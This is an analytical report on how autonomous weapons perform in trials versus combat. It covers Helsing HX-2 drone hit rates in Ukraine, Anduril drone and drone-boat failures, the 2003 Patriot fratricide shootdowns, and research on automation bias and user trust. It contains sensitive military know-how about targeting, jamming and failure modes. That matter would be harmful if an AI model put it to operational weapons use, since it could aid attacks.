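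At the front, Helsing's drone reached its target on 5 of 14 missions, or 36 per cent, according to internal German defence ministry information described in Politico's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). According to the same information, most of the failures were due to technical problems, such as unstable video, and not to Russian countermeasures. Helsing replied that there were too few flights to draw reliable conclusions, and that lower hit rates in combat were not unusual.

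Helsing is right that 14 missions leave the combat hit rate very uncertain, since they are compatible with anything from about 13 to 65 per cent. But they are enough to show that something had changed since the German trial. Nine of the 31 flights in the trial and in combat failed, all of them at the front. If the drone had been equally likely to fail in both places, the chance of all nine failures occurring at the front would have been about one in 10,000.

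One possible explanation is that the drones were different. Some of those tested in Ukraine lacked AI components for navigation, finding targets and guiding the final approach, according to a German military presentation reported by Bloomberg and cited in The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*. Helsing told The Defense Post that Bloomberg's main source was "unapproved and unverified". If the drones in the German trial had these components, the trial's result did not apply to the drones at the front, regardless of what the Russians did.

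The trial conditions may also have hidden a design fault. According to Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine*, the HX-2 had a fixed camera without zoom, so operators had to fly it dangerously close to targets to identify them and lost drones as a result. A crew has little need for zoom on a range where it already knows which truck is the target. Officials and company representatives said that the Ukrainian data came from an earlier configuration and that upgrades would improve performance.

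It is also unclear whether the hit rate counts drones that failed to launch. Militarnyi's *WELT* cites Bloomberg's finding that only a quarter of the HX-2s in one set of frontline tests managed to launch, apparently because of catapult faults. Kutielieva and Balachuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* that Helsing denied the drone often failed at take-off. If the launch rate and the hit rate are both right, and the 14 missions include only drones that got into the air, about one in 11 of the drones that crews tried to launch would have reached its target. A commander would need that figure to decide how many drones to bring.

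IMI, a German group critical of the arms industry, quotes a breakdown from the newspaper WELT for one Ukrainian unit. About 40 per cent of its missions ended in hits or near hits. Nearly a fifth of the drones crashed at launch or were lost in flight to jamming or defects, and about 15 per cent were lost to enemy fire or target-tracking failures. Both loss categories combine enemy action with faults in the drone, so they do not show how many losses Helsing could have prevented.

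Later reports were much more favourable. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine* describes an American exercise in Lithuania. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarises a UNITED24 Media video about Ukrainian soldiers using the drone. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) covers trials in Portugal, and *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) covers trials in Germany.

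| Place and time | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, October 2025 | 17 hits in 17 launches | Leak, in UNITED24 Media |
| Ukraine, by early 2026 | 5 targets reached in 14 missions | German ministry information, in Politico |
| Lithuania, by June 2026 | 15 hits and 2 near hits in 17 flights | US military, in Militarnyi |
| Ukraine, date not given | About 80 per cent | Soldiers on video, in Draft IDF |
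| Portugal, September–October 2026 | "100% strike rate" | Helsing, in Rozouvan |
| Germany, November 2026 | Passed, with shots and success rate undisclosed | Procurement office, in Höller |

The drone has probably improved. The exercise in Lithuania included jamming similar to Russia's, and an American reconnaissance drone could not operate under it, according to InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026), which relays a report in WELT. Helsing attributes the HX-2's progress to upgrades based on combat experience. But 15 hits in 17 flights is too small a sample to rule out a drone that misses a third of the time, and the most recent combat figure comes from a promotional video.

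Better data on the HX-2 should exist, but Ukraine's armed forces treat the effectiveness of weapons as restricted information. An industry source told Rozouvan that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025, though analysts cited in 24 Kanal's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг* found such claims hard to verify independently. With thousands of missions, Ukraine could calculate separate failure rates for heavy jamming, bad weather and moving targets.

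### Anduril's drones, and boats that collided

The American company Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. According to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. The Ghost is unarmed, but an autonomous weapon that mistakes its own position might search for targets in the wrong village.

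Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at first. It said an updated model, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 and showed that these problems had been solved. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company said the new model had also met the standard in US government electronic warfare tests. In January 2025, however, a Ghost X spun out of control during an American exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the fault. An Army spokesman praised the drone's performance in cold and hot weather, but said it needed better power management in extreme cold.

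Anduril also makes the Altius, a drone that can carry munitions, and calls it battle-ready. Two of them crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after a dive of 8,000 feet. The company described the crashes as isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Flight hours alone do not give a failure rate, and Reuters could not find out how many test flights had failed. The company's general defence is reasonable, since developers run tests to find faults, but a buyer who hears that a drone is battle-ready may assume that its developer has already found most of them.

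The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that in May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions. Anduril's public response to the critical coverage, as summarised by Chomsky, appears to refer to the same incident. The company said that several boats needed a tow to shore because of a software fault, and that testing resumed after a fix.

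Going idle was presumably a safety measure, but stopping can also be dangerous. In a second incident, during a naval test off California in July, one boat stalled, and another crashed into its side and flew over the deck while officials were trying to fix the software. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that weeks earlier a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

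A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. Tests of the boat or the software alone could easily miss a communication fault. The Navy and the two boatbuilders, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the boats and reportedly had its contract paused, said it stood behind the product's safety.

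*In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a Saronic boat sent overseas in March 2026 later rescued a downed helicopter crew. The rescue was useful, but it is little evidence of how a group of such boats would avoid each other under attack.

### Why trials and combat gave different results

Jamming is the explanation most people give first, and Defence24 mentions a briefing to Britain's parliament that attributed 75 per cent of Ukrainian drone losses to Russian electronic warfare. But causes are hard to assign, as the HX-2 figures show. Bloomberg's sources said that jamming cut the drone's links, while according to the German ministry's information, the cause was unstable video and other technical problems. Both accounts could describe the same event, because a weak transmitter may work perfectly on a test range without interference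 and fail as soon as there is some.

Weather and light also affect how far away software can recognise a target through a camera. CSIS reported that automatic target recognition worked at up to two kilometres in the best conditions, but at an average of one kilometre in combat. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers two kilometres in 72 seconds and one kilometre in 36. An operator who trained on clear days would therefore have half the expected time to check what the software had found.

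Decoys also make a hit rate less informative, because striking a plywood tank counts as a hit if the operator marked it as the target. CSIS says some AI models are designed to spot decoys that fool people. How often they succeed in tests would depend on whether the testers had examples of the decoys now in use.

The published explanations for the HX-2's failures include little about maintenance or tired crews, but trials usually don't show the effects of either. In a trial, the manufacturer can send engineers to prepare each drone, and they don't work under fire. At the front, a crew may have carried the catapult through mud and have two minutes to launch before moving. Awkward controls make the crew's job harder. According to Militarnyi, the HX-2's rigid touch controls forced operators into risky manoeuvres. A practised company pilot might have avoided them.

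These problems also combine. For example, cold weather might leave a battery with only enough power for one pass over the target, while jamming blurs the picture so that the operator needs two. The drone would pass separate tests for cold and jamming but fail when it faced both at once.

A supplier can also change the conditions in which a drone operates. According to 24 Kanal, SpaceX set a speed limit of about 160 kilometres per hour for moving Starlink terminals. President Zelensky said that such restrictions effectively prevented Ukraine's fast interceptor drones from working against Russian attack drones. An interceptor that had passed every test at 250 kilometres per hour would have lost its Starlink connection, although neither its software nor the enemy had changed.

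### How long a test result lasts

Dated cases give a rough idea of how quickly drone makers adapt. Anduril says it found a software fault that affected the Altius's launch tube and flew the drone successfully two days later. The HX-2 achieved its good results under jamming about half a year after the critical German presentation in November 2025. The redesigned Ghost arrived almost two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. So a software fix can take days, but a substantial improvement seems to take six months to two years.

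There is less evidence on the Russian side. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in the summer of 2026, according to 24 Kanal. By mid-October, Rozouvan's industry source said Russia was jamming Starlink around Donetsk. The timing would fit a Russian response within months, but the jamming may have started before the summer, and the source was promoting a drone that does not need Starlink.

A simple model shows how much the pace matters. Suppose that changes big enough to alter a weapon's failure rate arrive at random, once every T months on average. The chance that none has arrived t months after a test is

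e^(−t/T).

The values of T below are assumptions, one for an active front and one for a much slower contest:

| Age of the test result | A change every 3 months | A change every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 72% | 92% |
| 3 months | 37% | 78% |
| 6 months | 14% | 61% |
| 15 months | Under 1% | 29% |

Germany plans to equip its brigade in Lithuania in 2027, at least fifteen months after the German trial of October 2025. By then the trial's results would probably be out of date, even at the slower pace. Testing again in November 2026 was therefore sensible, although Höller notes that those live firings covered only the final approach and the warhead.

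Some test results stay valid much longer than others. A warhead's effect on a particular tank should stay the same until the armour changes, but a hit rate under jamming may be wrong by next month. Testers could give each figure its own review date, so that new jamming would not force them to repeat the warhead tests. An army could also buy drones in batches. Germany planned to acquire 4,350 HX-2s, and if they all came from one production run, a single enemy countermeasure could make the whole stock less useful.

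### From the front back to the laboratory

Developers learn from combat in Ukraine in several ways. Some regiments have analysts, such as Zhluktenko, who study what happened on missions. A specialised drone unit tests new models at the front, and the results can affect whether other units can order them. Helsing says the HX-2 was approved for frontline use after such tests and is now in the army's central ordering system. Manufacturers also go to the front. Anduril says its engineers have been in Ukraine almost continuously, watching the drones in use, collecting data, installing updates and checking whether they work.

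Calibre Defence reports that the HX-2 uses the same software as the HF-1, an earlier drone whose hardware comes from a Ukrainian company, and that Helsing keeps revising the software using experience from Ukraine. The HX-2 could therefore benefit from combat experience before flying its first mission. But the HF-1's flights could not have revealed problems with the HX-2's hardware, such as a bad catapult or a camera without zoom.

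Combat recordings can also improve simulators. Engineers can recreate a failed flight, as with the paired flights in the worked example. If the simulated drone fails in the same way, they can vary the conditions and try out a repair. They can then rerun every recorded flight as a test of later software. The simulators that train crews need the same updates, and Germany's planned HX-2 purchase included some. Without updates, new operators will practise against outdated jamming.

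Developers have the least data about the end of the flight, when the software steers the drone alone. Once jamming cuts the link, the drone can no longer send back video, and the impact usually destroys any recording on board.

### Is combat the best test?

Anduril argues that soldiers are better off with an "85 percent solution" today than a perfect one that arrives too late. The Pentagon similarly plans to use combat performance to decide which systems to expand under Project Agincourt, its autonomous warfare effort. The HX-2's record is good evidence for this view. Fourteen missions at the front exposed problems that 17 launches on a German range had not, and the drone's later results suggest that Helsing fixed at least some of them.

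But combat data are usually selective. Suppose a unit flies 100 missions and hits its target on 36. It keeps video of 30 hits and 5 misses, because most of the failed drones crashed early or lost their link. Counting the videos gives a hit rate of 86 per cent instead of 36. The 80 per cent figure from the soldiers in the UNITED24 Media video may be honest, but nobody can check it without a count of all the launches. Commanders also choose when to fly, so a drone kept for clear days will look better than one used in all weather.

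It is also harder to determine why a drone failed in combat. Testers on a range can switch off the jammer and fly the same route again, but a crew that loses a drone behind enemy lines often has only a frozen video image to work from. The manufacturer and the army also have different reasons for blaming the enemy or the equipment.

The most serious gap concerns civilians. The expert quoted by UNN warned that an error during a long autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. The figure of 5 out of 14 does not show what the other nine drones struck, if anything. A recorded hit may not show who was inside the vehicle, and nobody may be able to visit the site for months. A user could therefore have an accurate hit rate from thousands of missions and still be unable to reliably predict unintended engagements.

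Results from one war may also mislead in the next. Ukraine's successful naval drones are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, but the US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, for up to a few million dollars each. Victories in the Black Sea are weak evidence that the Navy's boats would work around Taiwan. On land, a classifier trained on thousands of Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may be poor at recognizing another army's vehicles in a city.

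A military could make combat a better test by writing down its predictions and deciding what to record before the first mission. Testers would use simulation and trials to predict the hit rate in each set of conditions. Crews would log every attempt to launch. A second drone would film a random sample of strikes, including some where the first drone lost its link, and analysts would count wrong targets and civilian harm as well as hits. If testers had predicted a hit rate of 90 per cent and analysts found 40 per cent in the sample, commanders would know within weeks that they could not rely on the simulation.

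## Patriot in Iraq in 2003: what tests and training led crews to expect

Success in combat can also lead users to expect too much of a weapon. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system had been in service for almost 20 years when it went to Iraq in March 2003, and its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made the Army very confident in it. Between 23 March and 2 April, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot he mistook for an enemy system. Militaries call attacks on their own side fratricide.

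### How Patriot classifies and fires

A typical battery includes a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The Army designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles, which were its assigned targets in Iraq. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft there, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. But crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

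Patriot's computer classifies each track, meaning each object the radar follows, by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. A transponder on a friendly aircraft should reply with a code, either unencrypted (Mode 1) or encrypted (Mode 4). Like an enemy missile, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply.

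Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to launch in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under human supervision. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls asking an engineer where the automatic mode's logic came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it's far easier to confuse one object with another.

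The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed this guidance in 1991 because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to control every step.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They checked for an IFF reply, got none, and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

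The inquiry found several contributory factors:

- Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado starting its descent met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. It had passed a check on the ground.
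- The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about what else was in the air.
- Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, not the ones specific to Iraq, and did not focus on spotting false alarms.

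The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to do almost the opposite, and waiting might have killed them if the aircraft had really been a missile.

US Central Command put more emphasis on the aircraft's part in the accident. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. But transponders can fail, so the British findings are more useful to testers, who need to know why nothing else stopped the launch.

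### The F-16

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a missile in response, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, says the missile destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* mentions only a radar.

The Defense Science Board reports that the battery was believed to be an enemy missile system. Its public summary does not say what the Patriot crew saw or believed, how long anyone had to decide, or whether the battery was about to fire. The incident is therefore weak evidence about Patriot crews, but it shows that a battery's radar can provoke an attack even when the battery has launched nothing.

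Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them, according to *Machine Failing*. In his last email home, Lt. Nathan White, a carrier-based F/A-18 pilot, wrote that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003).

### The F/A-18

A Patriot missile killed White near Karbala on 2 April, as he was returning from a mission.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley explains that they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found White's aircraft instead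 of a ballistic missile.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He does not say how many seconds the director had. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what they were trained to do.

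The official account is much less detailed. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The published summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. It took more than 20 months to appear, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

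Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains more specifically that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile trajectory, or "ghost track". If the radars were following White's jet, this would reconcile Hawley's account of a missile that did not exist with the official finding that the batteries misidentified the jet.

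### What the Army knew and what crews believed

In 2004 Hawley and his colleagues reviewed the incidents at the request of the general in charge of Army air defence. They read inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and warnings about it did not reach operator training or procedures. *Machine Failing*, citing Paul Scharre, adds that the tests had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

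Testers had found the type of error that destroyed the Tornado, but crews went to war believing that Patriot would not make that error. The Army's inquiry criticised training for emphasising rote drills, and called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot separately and reported three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Navy ships and airborne radar aircraft did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but it was a poor match for a war with nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days.

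This is the same problem as the tank-hunting munition on a road full of civilian traffic. There were two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. (*Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent because it also counts the F-16, which Patriot did not fire on.) By the formula in the worked example, testers would have needed about 60,000 simulated flights without a mistaken shootdown to support a limit of one in 20,000. They would also have had to include broken transponders and interfering radars in realistic proportions.

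It is less clear how much the operators knew. *Machine Failing* says that both operators and pilots knew most of the identification problems well, while Hawley says that users either were not told about the classification errors or were told and did little about them. Both could be right, because an operator might know that IFF often fails and still believe that the computer can tell a jet from a missile.

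Hawley and *Machine Failing* both trace the incidents to the way the Army buys software. The Army sets fixed requirements, a contractor builds the system, and operators test it only near the end, when it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design. This plausibly explains why known faults remained, but it is an interpretation. The British inquiry did not list procurement among the causes of the Tornado's loss, and *Machine Failing* relies heavily on Hawley for its account of Patriot.

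Hawley also says he warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. One of the Army's investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The published version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), appeared after the war, so it can't confirm how specific the original warning was. But over-reliance on automation was already a familiar problem, and experiments had demonstrated it in other settings.

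### What a realistic simulation could have revealed

The incidents involved several failures that call for different kinds of test. The last column is inference from the published accounts.

| Failure | Known before the war? | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot classifies an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | Yes, from operational tests | Simulated flights along planned routes, some without IFF |
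| Mode 4 IFF performs poorly | Yes, from exercises | Live trials to find the cause, simulation to find the consequences |
| The Tornado's IFF fails without warning its crew | Apparently not | Cutting the power to a real transponder |
| A battery lacks communications and codes | Not reported | A crew exercise with the same equipment missing |
| Radars create a false ballistic missile | Not reported | Several real radars operating near each other |
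| A "ready" order causes a launch | Apparently not by the director | A crew simulator that includes battalion headquarters |

The Tornado's misclassification would have been the easiest error to find, because the aircraft was following the published speeds and heights for returning to its base. Before the war, testers could have run those routes through Patriot's software with the simulated transponder switched off and checked whether the aircraft appeared as a missile. The British inquiry found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered the positions of the Patriot batteries. A simulation could have shown them which routes were dangerous.

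But earlier tests had already found the error, so finding it again would not have been enough. Crews needed to experience it in a simulator, where a friendly aircraft would appear as a missile and they would have a minute to decide whether to fire. The simulations also needed to include real missiles that looked much the same, or crews might have learned to wait every time.

The F/A-18 incident depended on several units working together. Patriot's initial operational test had only one flight mission simulator, the equipment that presents a battery with artificial targets, so testers could test only one battery at a time. They could not see what happened when the radars of two batteries interfered with each other. A simulation of several batteries would also have missed this interference unless its builders had modelled it. *Machine Failing* accepts that the fault was hard to foresee, but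 real radars on a test range might have revealed it.

The misunderstanding about the launchers arose from a safeguard that commanders added during the war without changing the software. The safeguard gave an ordinary order a new and lethal effect. The Army could hardly have run another full operational test in the ten days between the two shootdowns, but a few crews and a battalion officer could have tried the new procedure in a simulator. They would have found the problem at the first order to bring launchers to ready.

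### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands. Patriot units launched no more missiles, so the absence of further shootdowns does not show whether crews had become better at recognising friendly aircraft.

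A later modification, Weapon Safe, improved on the standby arrangement. It requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a track, as Hawley explained in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and began teaching operators how to question the computer's classification. The Defense Science Board had recommended going further by training crews in simulations with "unbriefed surprises".

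Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school developed a demonstration course to build expertise through deliberate practice, with experienced operators as instructors. Hawley reports positive results, but says the Army mostly adopted the extra training equipment and not the teaching method. He is not a neutral judge of a course he helped design, but J. Michael Gilmore, then head of the Pentagon's test office, also concluded after an operational test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

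In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors like those in Iraq still occurred during operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. He gave no error rates, so we cannot tell how much the changes had helped. It is encouraging that the tests included surprises, since a test that kept to the script might have made the problem look solved. But crews still did not stay in their jobs long enough to become truly proficient, and Hawley thought their training was still too short.

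Britain's remedies relied less on Patriot crews' skill. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and modifying Tornados to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. There were already procedures for aircraft without working IFF, but the Tornado's crew could not follow them because they did not know their IFF had failed.

### Weighing the shootdowns against the missiles

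The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

In 1991, a single Scud killed 28 American soldiers at a barracks in Saudi Arabia. Patriot failed to intercept it because of a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. If commanders in 2003 had been forced to choose between losing two aircraft and letting nine missiles through, many would have accepted the aircraft losses.

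There is some doubt about how impressive the interceptions were. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) describes a report in which Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out that the Iraqi missiles were slower and easier to hit than Scuds, and that Patriot could not cope with low-flying cruise missiles. The board conceded that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but argued that they were still somewhat demanding targets because their range was short and crews were trying to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

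The Army did not have to accept both shootdowns to get the nine interceptions. The crew that shot down the Tornado thought it was an anti-radiation missile. The British inquiry recommended narrower criteria for that kind of missile, which need not have affected any of the interceptions, since all nine were of ballistic missiles. The F/A-18 shootdown is a harder case because it involved the automatic mode that crews used against ballistic missiles. Even so, crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a month, which was a good argument for requiring an operator's consent when time allowed.

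That argument would be weaker in a war with dozens of missiles arriving at once. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against such attacks, and that operators who trust it too little could be overwhelmed. A crew therefore needs to know how often Patriot is wrong when many friendly aircraft are flying, and how much harm a delay could do during a large missile attack.

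Fratricide can also weaken missile defence. After the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire, troops in Iraq had much less protection against ballistic missiles. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

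## Experiments on how users form expectations

The Patriot crews trusted their computer's classifications partly because their training had taught them to. Nobody can test whether different training would have led them to hold their fire, but in an experiment researchers can change what people know about a machine and measure how they use it. Most of the experiments below concern advice that a person can accept or reject case by case. The user of an autonomous weapon may get only one decision, at launch, but still has to learn when the machine is likely to be wrong.

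### Calibrated trust

People with calibrated trust rely on a system more in conditions where it performs well and less where it performs badly. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

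As with the anti-radar munition and jamming, one overall accuracy figure is not enough to calibrate a user's trust. Suppose two munitions are for use in a region that has fog on one day in five (all figures are invented):

| | Correct attacks in clear weather | Correct attacks in fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition A | 98% | 58% | 90% |
| Munition B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A commander is willing to launch if at least 85 per cent of attacks will be correct. Knowing only that 90 per cent of each munition's attacks are correct overall, the commander would launch either one in any weather. Over 100 flights, munition A would make 10 wrong attacks, more than eight of them in the 20 flights in fog. A commander who knew the separate figures for each type of weather would not launch A in fog, and would get fewer than two wrong attacks from the other 80 flights, but would also miss about 12 correct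 attacks. The overall figure would have been enough for munition B, but nobody can tell from "90 per cent" alone which sort of munition it describes.

### Learning where a machine fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people work out where an AI system goes wrong. Participants hired online watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line and decided whether each was defective. An AI system called Marvin made a recommendation for each object. Participants could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was correct and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to see the right answer and earn nothing.

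If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting pays on average only when

4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8.

The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so participants could not become experts at the task. They could only do well by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One participant lost money on a small red circle and began overriding Marvin on those. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to override those too, and made a mistake on another red one before realising that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her mistakes in about the first 45 rounds. The pattern was very simple, and she found out immediately after each choice whether she had been right.

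People scored lower when Marvin failed on two combinations of features, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because each error then had more possible explanations.

Inconsistent errors were even harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 70 or 85 per cent of objects of one type but never on others, people gradually learned what to do. When it failed on 85 per cent of one type and 15 per cent of everything else, the share of people making the best choice stayed close to half.

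The payoffs may explain part of that last result. With a 15 per cent error rate, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of only 1 cent, so people lost very little by being too cautious. Bansal and colleagues also hired only 25 people for each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove those who weren't trying. Dropping them may have made people look like better learners than they are. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

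Still, the experiment shows that two systems with the same accuracy can produce different results when people use them. A munition that fails only in dust is easier to use safely than one that makes the same number of errors in no obvious pattern. An error can also look random because the user and the machine have different information. If a classifier depends on the heat of a vehicle's wheels and the operator has only an ordinary map and a weather report, its mistakes will seem arbitrary. Testers can help by describing failures using things the operator can observe, such as dry tracks and heavy lorries.

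Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate system if its errors are easier to predict. For a weapon, this makes sense only if commanders will keep it out of the conditions where it fails. If they are likely to use it everywhere, the more accurate version is safer.

### When a better version gives worse results

People who have learned where a machine fails can misjudge it after engineers improve it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call an update compatible if users can still rely on what they have already learned. They measured compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

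In a hypothetical example, a drone's software examines 100 vehicles, 20 of them in fog. The old version misidentifies 10 of the vehicles in fog and none of the others, so operators have learned to ignore it in fog and trust it in clear weather, and they never act on an error. The new version misidentifies only one vehicle in fog but four in clear weather. Its accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 per cent, but if the operators keep their old habits, they will now act on four errors.

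The researchers found that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed retraining with a heavier penalty for new errors than for those the earlier version already made. This can reduce accuracy, so developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up to keep the system consistent with what users already know about it.

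Testers who run the old and new versions of a weapon's software through the same simulated scenes could at least list the scenes that only the new version gets wrong. An experienced operator needs that list more urgently than the new version's overall accuracy, especially in a war like Ukraine's, where software may change faster than crews can relearn it.

### Who defers to a machine

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias in a military setting by surveying about 9,000 members of the public, roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

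Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still being tested.

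The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to defer to it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to recognise its limits. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent at the lowest scores, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the highest. People also switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

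The curve has the shape the researchers predicted, but it shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not they were right to. Somebody who switches from a wrong answer to a right one is using the advice well. The curve is also less certain at high scores than in the middle because few people had high scores. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

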